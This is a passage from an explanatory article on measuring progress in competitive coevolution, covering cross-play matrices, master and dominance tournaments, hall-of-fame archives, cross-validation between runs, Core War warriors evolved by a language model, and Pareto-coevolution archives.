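In a run with steady progress, each side gains the same amount between checkpoints:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 |
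|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | **50** | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| A2 | 60 | **50** | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| A3 | 70 | 60 | **50** | 40 | 30 |
| A4 | 80 | 70 | 60 | **50** | 40 |
| A5 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | **50** |

Every column rises from top to bottom, so A is improving against each version of B. Every row falls from left to right, so B is improving against each version of A.

In a run with regular cycling, both sides play rock-paper-scissors. Each starts with rock and then switches, at every checkpoint, to the move that beats the other's latest:

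| | B1 (rock) | B2 (paper) | B3 (scissors) | B4 (rock) | B5 (paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (rock) | **50** | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| A2 (paper) | 100 | **50** | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| A3 (scissors) | 0 | 100 | **50** | 0 | 100 |
| A4 (rock) | 50 | 0 | 100 | **50** | 0 |
| A5 (paper) | 100 | 50 | 0 | 100 | **50** |

Scores in each column go up and down, and equal scores line up in diagonal stripes. Row A4 is identical to row A1 because, after three checkpoints of learning, A is back where it began.

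In a run with limited memory, each side beats opponents from the previous two checkpoints but loses its advantage over older ones:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | **50** | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| A2 | 80 | **50** | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| A3 | 80 | 80 | **50** | 20 | 20 |
| A4 | 50 | 80 | 80 | **50** | 20 |
| A5 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 80 | **50** |

The first column rises to 80 and then drops back to 50, so A learned to beat B1 and later lost that ability. Five checkpoints are too few to rule out a slow cycle, in which the ability would return at checkpoint 7 or 8.

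To save effort, a developer might test each agent only against the opponent's previous checkpoint. A would then score 60% every time in the steady run, 80% in the run with limited memory and 100% in the cycling run, even though the cycling run makes no progress.

### CIAO plots and the master tournament

Cliff and Miller tested their pursuers and evaders by having each champion play the opposing champions of its own and all earlier generations. They called this test CIAO, for "current individual against ancestral opponent", and plotted each result as a shaded square. According to Cartlidge and Bullock, Cliff and Miller expected continual progress to appear as a smooth change in shade and cycling to appear as diagonal bands.

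For side A, a CIAO plot covers only the diagonal and the cells below it. Nolfi and Floreano use the whole square in *How Co-Evolution can Enhance the Adaptive Power of Artificial Evolution*, so each champion also plays opponents from later generations. They call this a master tournament. An agent's score is the number of opposing champions it beats from the entire run, so the scores can also be used to find the best agent the run produced.

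The two wheeled robots in the 47-centimetre arena were tested against opponents from earlier and later generations. Over ten repetitions of the experiment, the average score did not rise with the generations. Even in the best run, periods of improvement ended in sudden drops, and predators did no better against older prey than against prey from later generations.

Nolfi and Floreano then watched the robots and found a four-step cycle. Predators that chased caught prey that sat still, so the prey started driving fast. The predators then stopped chasing and waited for the fast prey. This made sitting still safe again, and once the prey went back to it, the predators went back to chasing. In the best run, the prey adopted fast driving in generation 21, dropped it 15 generations later, and rediscovered it in generations 58 and 98.

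The same test gave a different result when the experiment changed. In one version, each robot trained against opponents drawn at random from all earlier generations instead of the last ten champions. The tournament scores climbed almost to the maximum, but they should be discounted somewhat because training against the archive was very close to practising for the test. In another version, training opponents still came from the last ten generations, but the prey also had a camera with a wide field of view. Scores again rose significantly, although the predators' scores slipped in the last 20 generations of the best run. This second version gives cleaner evidence that a master tournament can distinguish a run that progresses from one that cycles.

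Matches against future opponents can also show that a run discarded a good agent. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon evolved simulated creatures, made of jointed blocks, that fought in pairs over a cube. Around generation 110 of one 500-generation run, population 2 had a champion that could beat every champion they sampled from population 1, including later ones. Selection soon replaced it with a creature that got slightly closer to the cube against the current opponent. Population 1 then evolved a counter to this more specialised creature and took the lead. A CIAO plot for population 2 would have shown that the old champion beat its past opponents, but not that it would have beaten its future ones.

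### What the tests cost

Suppose a run lasts $n$ generations with $p$ agents on each side, and each agent plays one match per generation against the other side's last champion. Training takes $2np$ matches. The full matrix takes $n^2$, so the ratio between them is

$$\frac{n^2}{2np} = \frac{n}{2p}$$

With 700 generations and populations of 100, training takes 140,000 matches and the matrix takes 490,000, or 3.5 times as many. Doubling the number of generations doubles this ratio. If chance affects the results, the developer must play several games per cell, which multiplies the matrix's total by that number.

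The obvious way to reduce the number of matches is to use fewer checkpoints. Miconi and Channon kept about every tenth champion, which reduced a matrix of 250,000 cells to 2,500. They argue that the smaller matrix loses only short-term detail but preserves long-term trends, and that it is easier to read because full matrices are often a disorderly scatter of dots.

This holds for a slow, steady trend, but a fast cycle is itself short-term detail. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors run above continues, and the developer keeps only every third checkpoint. Every saved agent plays rock, every cell is 50%, and the agents seem not to have changed. If the developer keeps every second checkpoint, the saved moves are rock, scissors, paper, rock and so on. Each saved agent loses to the opponent saved just before it, although every switch in the run was to a winning move. Saving checkpoints at irregular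 intervals or completely filling in a small block of the matrix makes such misleading results less likely.

Sampling can also create false patterns. When Cartlidge and Bullock sampled a single simulation at every 50th time step, their plot showed a vertical line down the middle that was absent from the full data.

### A ladder of dominant strategies

Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, wanted a method that needed less computation. They evolved neural networks for a duel between two simulated robots, which gather food for energy and then try to collide with a weaker rival. To decide which of two networks was better, they ran 288 games between them with the food in different places and counted wins. A single evolutionary run already took five to ten days.

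Their method, the dominance tournament, keeps a short list of dominant strategies:

1. The first generation's champion becomes the first dominant strategy, $d_1$.
2. Each later champion plays the strategies on the list.
3. If it is superior to every one of them, it joins the list. If it loses to any of them, it does not.

Suppose a run of 500 champions produces 15 dominant strategies. The tournament needs at most $500 \times 15 = 7{,}500$ comparisons, or about 2.2 million games. Testing every pair of champions would take 124,750 comparisons, or about 36 million games.

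Stanley and Miikkulainen also objected in principle to the master tournament. If A beats 499 of 500 opponents and B beats 498, the tournament ranks A higher even if B beats A. By contrast, no strategy on their list can lose to an earlier one, so the list cannot contain a cycle.

But the players on a list without cycles don't necessarily get better. Suppose the three players from the numbers game appear in the order $a = (1, 6)$, $c = (2, 4)$, $b = (4, 5)$. Player $a$ starts the list, and $c$ joins it by beating $a$. Player $b$ beats $c$ but loses to $a$, so the tournament rejects it, although its two numbers have the highest sum. The list then records the step from $a$ to $c$ as an advance, even though the sum fell from 7 to 6.

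The objection about 499 and 498 wins also applies only to the total, because the matrix still contains every individual result, including the match between A and B if the two can play each other. Miconi and Channon similarly object that the dominance tournament discards so much information that its list may not capture the overall course of a run. For example, a long gap without new dominant strategies could mean that the agents have stopped improving, that they are cycling, or that one early champion happens to be hard for all later ones to beat.

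### The tartan problem

Real matrices seldom look like the ideal ones. Cartlidge and Bullock collected 22 plots from eight publications and sorted them by appearance:

| Appearance | Number of plots |
|---|---|
| Tartan: an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles | 10 |
| Smooth change in shade, indicating progress | 8 |
| Nearly uniform, indicating no progress | 4 |
| Regular diagonal bands, indicating cycling | 0 |

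Some researchers had taken the tartan pattern as evidence of cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock tested this reading in three rock-paper-scissors experiments, each with two populations over 256 generations.

In their baseline experiment, each player was a set of three probabilities, one each for rock, paper and scissors. Each mutation shifted a probability by up to 30 percentage points, so players could adjust gradually. The populations completed a full cycle in about 40 to 45 generations. At generation 120, the best player in population B always played paper. Population A switched to scissors within five generations, B turned to rock, A turned to paper, and B was back to paper by about generation 165. The plot showed clear diagonal bands after blurring and edge detection, as Cliff and Miller had predicted.

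The next experiment used the same game, but each player was now a small flow chart. Each box named a move, and the opponent's reply determined which box came next. A mutation could add or remove a box, change its move or redirect an arrow. Many mutations had no effect on play, while others changed it completely. The populations still cycled, but at an uneven pace, which produced a tartan pattern in the plot. In generation 23, for example, the best player in population A was playing rock and the best in population B was playing paper. Population A needed scissors to win, but didn't find it until generation 37.

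In the last experiment, Cartlidge and Bullock kept the flow charts but removed selection, so every player had the same chance of reproducing whatever its score. The plot showed a tartan pattern again, even though nothing was adapting.

If A's champion keeps the same strategy for ten generations, the matrix has ten identical consecutive rows. When the strategy changes, the next row differs abruptly, which leaves a horizontal line across the whole plot. Changes in B's champion leave vertical lines in the same way. For example, if both champions play rock from generation 50, A switches to paper at generation 55, and B switches to scissors at generation 60, the plot shows a plain rectangle of 5 by 10 generations. Any process that alternates between keeping a strategy and abruptly switching will fill the plot with such rectangles, whether selection or chance picks the next strategy.

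Even a regular cycle doesn't always produce diagonal bands. Suppose the wheeled robots went through their four-step cycle at a constant pace. Because predators and prey have two strategies each, every row would have one of only two patterns, and the matrix would look like a chessboard.

Cartlidge and Bullock expect irregular cycles to be much more common than regular ones, because a population has to find each counter-strategy by trial and error, and the time this takes varies. It varies more if many mutations don't affect fitness, or if the sides disengage and drift until a lucky mutation restarts the contest. A simulation of three bacterial strains that displace each other in a cycle supports this explanation. All three strains were always present somewhere on the grid, so none had to arise by mutation, and the cycle in the patch that Cartlidge and Bullock examined was fairly regular.

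To tell irregular cycling from drift, they recommend combining the matrix with other evidence, such as an event plot. For their plot, they picked two events, "B's champion mostly plays rock" and "A's champion mostly plays paper", and marked every generation in which each occurred. In the flow-chart experiment, A always turned to paper after B turned to rock, though on two of eight occasions A turned to paper without B's rock. In the experiment without selection, the events had no consistent order, and one population's behavior did not help predict the other's.

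An event plot requires someone to know which behaviours are worth marking, which is easy in a game with three moves and much harder in hide-and-seek. Nolfi and Floreano could defend their claim of cycling because they had watched their robots and could name the strategies that recurred. When nobody can name the strategies, a developer could adapt the experiment without selection as a control, by repeating a short stretch of training with randomly assigned rewards and building a second matrix. If the two matrices look alike, the original gives no evidence that the agents were responding to each other.

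### Testing whole populations

All of these methods follow champions, the members judged best. Bader-Natal and Pollack object that "best" has no single meaning in coevolution. Most earlier work chose as champion the member that scored highest against the other side's last champion, but a different criterion may choose a different member and so produce a different matrix. The training algorithm may not use the analyst's criterion.

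A champion may also differ from the rest of its population. Bader-Natal and Pollack (2005), in *Towards Metrics and Visualizations Sensitive to Coevolutionary Failures*, present an example in which the champions' matrix looks like a success and the whole-population matrix looks like a failure. A developer checking whether training is healthy should look at the population, since it produces the next generation. An auditor worried about the most capable agent should look at the champion, because a developer can deploy that one and delete the rest.

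Their alternative works on two populations, candidates $C$ and tests $T$, which could be predators and prey. Bader-Natal and Pollack calculate it as follows:

1. Play every candidate in generation $i$ against every test in generation $k$. Count a win for the candidate as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, and call the average $E(C_i, T_k)$. These averages fill the matrix.
2. Take the newest candidates, $C_i$, and the oldest ones still on record, $C_o$. For each generation of tests on record, note +1 if the newest candidates have the higher average, 0 if the averages are equal and −1 if the newest have the lower one.
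3. Average these marks over the $|T|$ generations of tests on record:

$$\text{CPerf}_i = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{k} \operatorname{sign}\bigl[E(C_i, T_k) - E(C_o, T_k)\bigr]$$

4. Do the same for the tests, with the sign reversed because a low score for the candidates is a good one for the tests. The average of the two results is the overall measure.

A value of +1 means the newest generation does better than the oldest against every recorded opponent, and −1 means it does worse against all of them. Because the value compares only these two generations, brief fluctuations between them don't directly affect it.

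The three matrices at the start of the section illustrate the measure, if each cell stands for a population average and A supplies the candidates. In the steady run, row A5 beats row A1 in all five columns, so the measure is +1, as it was at every earlier checkpoint. In the cycling run, the values from checkpoint 2 onwards are 1, −0.33, 0 and 0.6, and they later settle into a repeating pattern of about −0.33, 0 and 0.33. In the run with limited memory, the values are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.6. If that run continued in the same way, the value would be 0.4 after ten checkpoints and 0.04 after a hundred, because the newest agents have an advantage against only a few of the recorded opponents.

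Disengagement instead pushes B's value towards zero as ties accumulate. Once A wins every match, B's newest and oldest generations both lose every match against A's new agents, so each such comparison is a tie. A's value may stay high, since its newest generation beats opponents that its first generation could not.

| Type of run | Measure over time, with all generations kept | Cells in the matrix |
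|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Stays near +1 for both sides | Change steadily along rows and columns |
| Cycling | Swings above and below zero | Rise and fall repeatedly |
| Forgetting | Starts high, then sinks towards zero | Old gains disappear |
| Disengagement | Sinks towards zero for the losing side | A growing block has the same extreme score |

Forgetting and disengagement both bring the measure down towards zero, so an analyst also needs the matrix to tell them apart. Bader-Natal and Pollack tried the measure on variants of the numbers game, where they could calculate every player's true ability, and found that it followed true ability closely. They also tried it on rock-paper-scissors, which has no scale of true ability. These tests are encouraging but informal, because Bader-Natal and Pollack compared graphs of individual runs by eye and did not report how often the diagnoses were correct.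 They list forgetting among the behaviours they can distinguish, but none of their example runs is labelled as forgetting.

The measure also depends on the choice of baseline. The oldest generation is usually close to random, so almost any learning beats it. In the steady run, the measure reached +1 at checkpoint 2 and would have stayed there even if both sides had then stopped learning. A developer can avoid this by keeping only the most recent generations, so that the baseline moves forward. But with a window of two checkpoints, the cycling run scores a perfect +1 every time, because each new move does better than the last against both recorded opponents. Bader-Natal and Pollack show the same simulation with windows of 50 and 300 generations and warn that the choice can change the interpretation. Once the matrix exists, calculating the measure with several windows takes little extra computation.

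The matrix takes a lot of computation. Every cell now needs a match between every pair of opposing members, so 700 generations with populations of 100 take $700^2 \times 100^2$, or 4.9 billion, matches. Keeping every tenth generation reduces this to 49 million, which is still 350 times as much computation as training. A run that trains a single network on each side avoids this problem, because each checkpoint is the whole population.

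### How much can an overseer conclude?

An overseer can get good evidence on whether the agents are still learning by comparing the last few rows of a cross-play matrix. Suppose the matrix has 50 columns with 100 games per cell. The difference between two rows has a standard error of about 7 points in one column but only about 1 point when averaged over all 50. A gain of 3 or 4 points between the last two checkpoints would therefore be hard to explain by chance, even if the training score had been flat for weeks.

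The lack of such a gain is harder to interpret. As with fixed benchmarks, past opponents can become too easy, or gains against some can cancel out losses against others. The overseer should look at individual columns as well as the average. If a column falls, the agents no longer beat an opponent they used to beat, so an earlier checkpoint is worth testing.

The matrix contains only results, so it is weak evidence of what the agents have learned. Miconi and Channon suggest that agents with nearly identical columns are probably of a similar type. They also found two champions whose columns stood out because only those two could beat a certain group of opponents. Comparing columns is a useful way to choose which checkpoints to watch.

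To build the matrix, an overseer also needs working checkpoints of both sides from throughout the run. An auditor who receives only the final agent can't reconstruct them, so a regulator who wants the option of such a test would have to ask the developer before training starts to save them. OpenAI has compared attacker and defender checkpoints of language models in this way, so the method isn't limited to small robots or toy games.

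Even a complete matrix includes only opponents from the same run, so it can show historical progress but not global progress.

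## Does beating past opponents mean being better overall?

A predator that beats every prey its own run has produced may still fail against prey from anywhere else. An experiment with the wheeled robots in the 47-centimetre arena, meant to stop their cycling, gave an early sign of this.

### A clearer arms race without better robots

The solution was a hall of fame, an archive that permanently keeps the best individual from every generation and supplies opponents for training. Evolutionary algorithms already kept good individuals as parents. Rosin and Belew proposed also keeping them as opponents, because an old champion can still serve as a test long after better ones have replaced it. Nolfi and Floreano used this method in the version of the robot experiment where opponents came from all earlier generations and the tournament scores climbed almost to the maximum.

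The robots found the same types of strategy as before, but they usually kept one and refined it instead of abruptly switching. But even in the best run, there were two periods when the prey lost to most of the predators from a few generations earlier.

Those matches couldn't show whether the hall of fame had produced better robots, because robots from the two versions of the experiment had never met. Miconi and Channon recount that when they did meet, the hall of fame gave a modest advantage with the original robots, smaller than the tournament curves had suggested. When the prey also had cameras, the robots that had evolved without a hall of fame tended to win, even though the hall of fame had again produced the clearer arms race. Results varied a lot between repetitions, so this is weak evidence that a hall of fame does harm, but better evidence that the run with the more impressive matrix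 need not contain the better robots.

Nolfi and Floreano had expected a drawback of this kind, because a growing archive weakens the pressure to handle new opponents. After 100 generations, a robot that draws ten opponents from 100 champions meets, on average, one from the last ten generations. After 1,000 generations, only about one robot in ten would meet any opponent that recent. Miconi calls this "ossification". Each new champion makes up a smaller share of the archive, so training gradually becomes training against a fixed set of opponents.

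### Testing on the training set

Selection acts on results against current opponents. A hall of fame adds past opponents to the current ones, so selection also produces historical progress. Miconi points out that no similar method could guarantee global progress, because it would have to include opponents that nobody has found yet.

The block creatures that fought over a cube show that a creature can do better than its peers against the current rival and still be weak overall. Around generation 250 of one run, population 1 produced a new type of champion that nothing in population 2 could beat. The algorithm considered only scores against the current opponent, so population 2's next champion was the creature that lost to it least badly. That creature did poorly against a wide range of other opponents, including many that its predecessors had beaten. Miconi and Channon call this "confusion".

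In *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"* (2009), Miconi compares the usual ways of measuring progress to the machine-learning mistake of testing a program on its training examples. A spam filter that has memorised 1,000 emails will classify them all correctly but may fail on the next one. In a cross-play matrix, each side's past champions are the other side's training examples. A master tournament adds opponents from later generations, which an early agent has never met. But these later opponents descend from ones that the agent's ancestors did meet, so they probably share many of the same habits.

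Miconi doesn't conclude that historical evidence is worthless. If the first champion in a run beats nobody and the last beats everybody, it is reasonable to suspect that the last is better in general. Smaller gains may reveal nothing about other opponents. There is also a theoretical result behind the warning. Ficici proved that if "better" means a higher average score, even a run that never discards any information can move away from the best strategy overall, at least for a time. (Some other criteria, such as Nash equilibrium, do come with a guarantee.)

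### Opponents from another run

Machine learning avoids the spam filter's problem by keeping some examples out of training. For co-trained agents, separate training runs can supply those examples. Agents from two runs that never interact can't adapt to each other, so each run's agents can be used to test the other's. Miconi and Channon call this cross-validation.

Miconi and Channon tried it on two runs of the block creatures. Populations 13-A and 13-B had evolved against each other in one run, and 3-A and 3-B in the other. Every champion played the champions of all three other populations. This took 15,000 contests, because they had kept only about every tenth champion for their coarse-grained matrices. Using all 500 champions per population would have taken 1.5 million.

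| Champions (approximate generations) | Against the 50 opponents from their own run | Against all 150 opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 13-B, generations 340 and 360 | Beat all of them | Beat almost all of them |
| 13-B, generations 110 and 280–300 | Beat all of them | Beat far fewer |
| 3-A, generations 250, 260 and 330 | Beat all of them | Did much worse than 13-A |
| 13-A, after generation 100 | None beat all of them | Did much better than 3-A |

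The champions in the top two rows have identical records within their own run, so no analysis of that run's results could have distinguished them. Selection replaced the generation 110 champion with a more specialised one, which looked like a serious loss in that run's matrix. In cross-validation, however, the generation 110 champion ranks well below its relatives from generations 340 and 360, so the loss may have mattered less than it seemed.

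The bottom two rows are more worrying for an overseer. Some champions of 3-A never lost to an opponent from 3-B, while every champion of 13-A lost to at least one from 13-B, yet 13-A was the stronger population. The likely explanation is that 3-B was easier to beat than 13-B. For the same reason, an auditor who compared two developers' internal matrices could rank the weaker agents higher.

With only two runs, each champion's 150 opponents came from just three populations: 50 from its own run and 50 from each side of the other run. They were therefore not 150 separate tests. The size of this problem depends on how similar relatives are. Suppose an agent's results against any two opponents from the same run have a correlation of $\rho$. Then $m$ opponents from each of $R$ runs give about as much information as

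$$\frac{Rm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

unrelated opponents. If $\rho = 0.5$, 50 opponents from one run are worth about two unrelated ones, while five opponents from each of ten runs are worth about 17. A developer who can afford a fixed number of matches should therefore add runs before adding checkpoints. The obstacle is that each extra run costs as much as the original. Checkpoints from smaller or abandoned runs would be cheaper, though they may be too weak to reveal much about the best agents.

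Miconi also used opponents from separate runs to compare training methods for creatures that fought each other directly. Each method had 14 runs, and champions met only after their runs had used equal numbers of contests. One method tested each creature against the current enemy champion and three others from the last 15 generations. In the second half of training, this method did significantly better than testing against the three best current enemies (p < 0.032), but not significantly better than testing against the four best (p < 0.194). Early in training, the archive seemed to be a slight handicap. These results are modest evidence that a short archive may provide some of the benefit of a hall of fame without the ossification.

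### Discarding gains that don't generalise

Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, brought the idea of a validation set into training itself. Their Generalist method keeps 80 predators and 80 prey, and a phase of predator training works like this:

1. Sort the prey into groups according to which predators do well against them, and take the best prey from each group. This gives ten strong opponents with different weaknesses.
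2. Take the predators that do best against each of those ten prey, and train them against only those ten for 100 generations.
3. Score the 80 original predators and the ten newly trained ones against all 80 prey. The training phase did not use 70 of these.
4. Keep the best 80 of the 90 predators.

After several such phases, the predators stay fixed and the prey train in the same way. An invented example shows what the third step adds:

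| Predator | Training prey caught | Other prey caught | All prey caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 of 10 | 35 of 70 | 40 of 80 |
| After training, version X | 9 of 10 | 21 of 70 | 30 of 80 |
| After training, version Y | 7 of 10 | 42 of 70 | 49 of 80 |

Version X is the best of the three against the training prey alone, but it does worse than the predator it came from across all 80 prey, so it is likely to be among the ten that the method discards. Simione and Nolfi call changes like this "opportunistic".

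They ran the method five times for 150,000 generations each. They also ran a control in which every robot trained against all 80 opponents, leaving none for validation. A predator scored close to 1 for a fast catch and 0 for no catch. By the end, the Generalist predators averaged about 0.25 against prey of their own generation and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The control showed no sign of historical or global progress, although its robots trained against eight times as many opponents, so adding current opponents was evidently not enough to produce such progress.

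Simione and Nolfi measured global progress partly by testing robots against later opponents from the same run, a test open to Miconi's objection. They also tested the final Generalist robots against the control's final robots. The Generalist predators caught the control's prey more easily than they caught Generalist prey, and the Generalist prey escaped the control's predators more easily than they escaped Generalist predators. This second test is stronger evidence that the Generalist robots were better, because the opponents came from separate runs.

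Such outside tests are still needed despite the 70 extra prey, which are unseen only within one phase. Results against these prey decide which predators survive, and any of the prey may become a training opponent in the next phase. Over 1,500 phases, the two populations could adapt to quirks unique to them.

### Four methods on an equal budget

*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) reports a larger comparison of four methods, using simulated predators and prey in an arena three metres square. The predators were 15% slower, to keep the contest balanced. Each method ran ten times, for 75 billion evaluation steps per run. The Generalist method's validation steps counted towards its total, so it got no extra computation.

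At the end, they took one champion predator and one champion prey from each of the 40 runs and tested every predator against every prey, for 1,600 pairings. The predator's score again ranges from 0 for an escape to nearly 1 for a fast catch, and the prey's score is 1 minus the predator's.

| Method | Opponents used in training | Predators' average | Prey's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Random champions from all earlier generations (a plain hall of fame) | 0.282 | 0.511 |
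| Maxsolve* | The same, but the archive holds at most 25,000 champions and drops inferior ones | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | Random champions from an archive that ten separate populations fill together | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | Ten current opponents, with the rest of the population as a check | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Each predator met 40 prey, only one of which came from its own run, so success here can't come mainly from familiarity. The Generalist champions did significantly better than those of every other method, in both roles. Archive* did significantly better than the plain archive, but Maxsolve* did not. The Archive* result suggests that variety among the stored opponents matters.

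These averages are still relative scores, so the table ranks the methods without measuring how good any of them is.

Nolfi and Pagliuca also built master tournaments within the runs. All four methods made progress over the long term, but only the Generalist robots improved in every phase of training, while the others sometimes got worse. The master tournaments and the matches between runs therefore favoured the same method, whereas they had disagreed in the camera version of the 1998 experiment. The new study doesn't settle that older disagreement, because each of its four methods used an archive, a validation step, or both. It also covers only one game, and Nolfi and Pagliuca leave open whether the ranking would hold in others.

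The best Generalist champions did well against almost all the other methods' champions, but some champions still had odd weaknesses. Two of the Generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 champion prey from the other methods, and two of the Generalist prey did equally well against the other methods' predators. However, one Generalist predator that is effective against most prey spins harmlessly on the spot when it meets a particular prey that moves back and forth. That prey came from a different run, so it can't have developed this movement against this predator. Another champion predator keeps making the same avoidable attack on a prey that circles it anticlockwise.

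Such weaknesses are hard to see in an average score. If a predator's score fell from 0.6 to 0 against one of 40 opponents, its average would drop by only 0.015. Nolfi and Pagliuca noticed these cases by watching the robots, and only because the pool happened to contain prey that exposed the weaknesses.

### Evolved programs against human ones

Opponents from other runs usually have the same arena, sensors and scoring rule as the agents they test, so they may all miss the same strategies. In Core War, researchers can use less closely related opponents, because people have been writing warriors for the game since 1984.

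Kumar and colleagues first had their language model evolve a specialist program to beat each of 294 human warriors. Of these warriors, 89.1% lost to at least one specialist, and 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one. But the average specialist could beat or tie only 27.9% of them.

Which figure matters depends on how someone would use the programs. A person who has to enter one warrior without knowing the opponent should expect about 27.9%, but could get close to 96.3% by keeping the whole collection and choosing after seeing the opponent. An overseer who tests only the best single agent from a run may therefore miss what its agents could achieve as a set.

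The full Digital Red Queen method is meant to produce more general warriors by adding opponents over time. In each round, the language model evolves a new warrior to beat the champions of earlier rounds, which all fight in the same battle. The old champions never change, so they act as a hall of fame. Within a round, the system keeps the best program of each behavioural type, defined by how many processes the program starts and how much memory it touches. Without this variety, the search performed significantly worse, especially in later rounds.

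Each of the 96 runs started from a different human warrior. Generality is the share of the 317 human test warriors that a program beats or ties. It rose regardless of how many earlier champions each new warrior had to face, even when it faced only the previous one. Extending the history from one champion to ten cut the number of three-way cycles by 77%, but the runs with many cycles were becoming more general too. An overseer who finds cycles in a matrix therefore shouldn't assume that the agents have stopped improving against everyone else.

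Warriors from different runs also came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against each of the human warriors, and these scores varied less between runs as the rounds went on. The source code, which they compared using a text-embedding model, stayed as varied as before. They liken this to eyes and wings, which evolved independently in different species.

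If unrelated runs approach the same behaviour, that behaviour probably reflects the game more than the quirks of any one set of opponents. However, the convergence was weak and showed up only in statistics over many runs. It could also have arisen because the same language model wrote every program, so the runs were not fully independent. Another possible cause is that programs that beat nearly all of the human warriors must have similar lists of scores, even if they play differently.

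### What human opponents can and cannot certify

The rise in generality is better evidence of improvement than any match between the evolved warriors. Because the human programs are a fixed benchmark, weaker opposition cannot explain the rise, and overseers can compare runs and methods directly. Regulators can also understand what it means to beat most programs that people have written, whereas "beats generation 400" means little to an outsider.

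The human warriors came from two public code collections, so some of them may have been in the language model's training data. This probably didn't help much, because a warrior that the model wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% of human warriors on average. A model with better knowledge of the game could make the test much less independent.

A held-out set also loses some of its value whenever someone uses it to choose an agent. One of the evolved warriors beats 254 of the 317 human programs and ties another 14, for a generality of 84.5%. Kumar and colleagues picked it as an example of a strong performer, so part of that score may be luck. They would need to test it against human programs that played no part in the choice to get an unbiased score.

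Even a perfect record would leave room for doubt. Suppose an agent loses to 1% of all the programs that people might write. Its chance of getting through 317 randomly chosen ones without a loss is

$$0.99^{317} \approx 4\%$$

The 317 programs are not a random sample, because they include only what people chose to publish in two places. If they were, beating all of them would be fairly good evidence that the agent loses to fewer than about 1% of such programs. The set may also contain few programs designed to counter evolved warriors, if those warriors play in ways that no human author anticipated.

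An average score also measures performance against a randomly drawn opponent, but in a real contest someone may be able to choose the opponent. Anyone who wanted to beat the warrior with 84.5% generality could look through the results and pick one of the 49 human programs that beat it.

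## Can a newly trained opponent expose what other tests miss?

An overseer can train a new opponent solely to beat the agent, rather than search existing opponents for one that wins. How much a loss to this opponent counts against the agent depends on what "better" means.

### Three meanings of "better"

A solution concept is a rule that specifies which strategies count as solutions. Ficici (2005), in *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, examined which of these rules allow a search to improve steadily. An invented example with three predators and four prey shows how much the choice of rule matters. The cells give the share of chases that end in a catch:

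| Predator | Prey 1 | Prey 2 | Prey 3 | Prey 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinter | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 70% |
| All-rounder | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Plodder | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the solution is the predator with the highest average score, the sprinter wins.

Pareto dominance treats each prey as a separate test and keeps every predator that no other predator dominates. The all-rounder dominates the plodder, so the rule drops the plodder. The sprinter and the all-rounder each do better against some prey, so the rule keeps both without ranking them.

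In a Nash equilibrium, the prey's side also chooses its strategy. If the predators' side relied on the sprinter, the prey's side would always send prey 4 and hold the sprinter to 10%. The all-rounder guarantees 60% whatever the prey's side does, and using the sprinter some of the time only lowers that guarantee. The equilibrium choice is therefore the all-rounder, although its average is 10 points lower than the sprinter's.

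The average is a sensible choice if the agent will meet opponents much like those in the pool, and the Nash equilibrium is sensible if someone will pick the opponent. Pareto dominance suits a developer who doesn't want to lose any skill, but with enough tests it rules out almost no agents. Suppose two agents each pass any given test half the time, independently. The chance that the first does at least as well as the second on every test is $0.75^{10} \approx 6\%$ with ten tests and less than one in a million with 50.

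Jaśkowski and Krawiec, in *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution*, reduce this problem by grouping tests that measure the same skill at different levels of difficulty. One example is a small version of Nim, a game in which players take sticks from piles. It has 144 strategies, but many always get the same results as others. Merging these leaves six strategies for the first player and nine for the second, and two skills are enough to preserve every dominance relation among the first player's six.

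### Archives that never slide back

Once a developer has chosen a solution concept, an archive can guarantee that a run never gets worse by that standard. A hall of fame cannot guarantee this, because it keeps opponents for how well they play rather than how informative they are as tests.

*The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* (de Jong, 2004) shows that the obvious fix, an archive that keeps only the non-dominated learners and the non-dominated tests, also fails. Suppose a learner passes easy test A but fails hard test B. Test B looks like the better test, so the archive deletes A. Then a second learner arrives that passes B but fails A. With A gone, the second learner seems to dominate the first and replaces it. The archive has now lost the ability to pass A and has no record of the loss.

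De Jong's algorithm avoids this by treating the two sides differently:

1. Remove every learner that another archived learner dominates on the archived tests.
2. Generate new learners and new tests.
3. Add any new test that is needed to show that a new learner is useful, or that gives a so far undefeated new learner its first defeat. Never remove a test.
4. Add each new learner that is useful, meaning that no archived learner dominates it or has exactly the same results.
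5. Return to step 1.

In the example, test A now stays, so the archive keeps both learners. If a third learner later passes both tests, it replaces the other two with no loss of tested ability.

The guarantee has two parts. First, if an archived learner can pass a set of archived tests, then at every later time some archived learner can pass that whole set. This holds because tests never leave the archive, and a learner leaves only when another does at least as well on every archived test. Second, every new learner passes a set of tests that no single archived learner could pass before. If an old learner had already passed every test the new one passes, it would match or dominate the new one, and step 4 would have kept the new one out.

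The proof assumes that every test ends in a pass or a fail, and that repeating it would give the same result. If luck affected the matches, a lucky learner could replace a better one. The archive also needs unlimited room for tests, and new improvements from time to time. If the possible learners and tests are finite in number, and each has some chance of appearing, the archive eventually reaches the best possible set. This may take a very long time. For example, the predator robots with 256 bits had about $10^{77}$ possible controllers.

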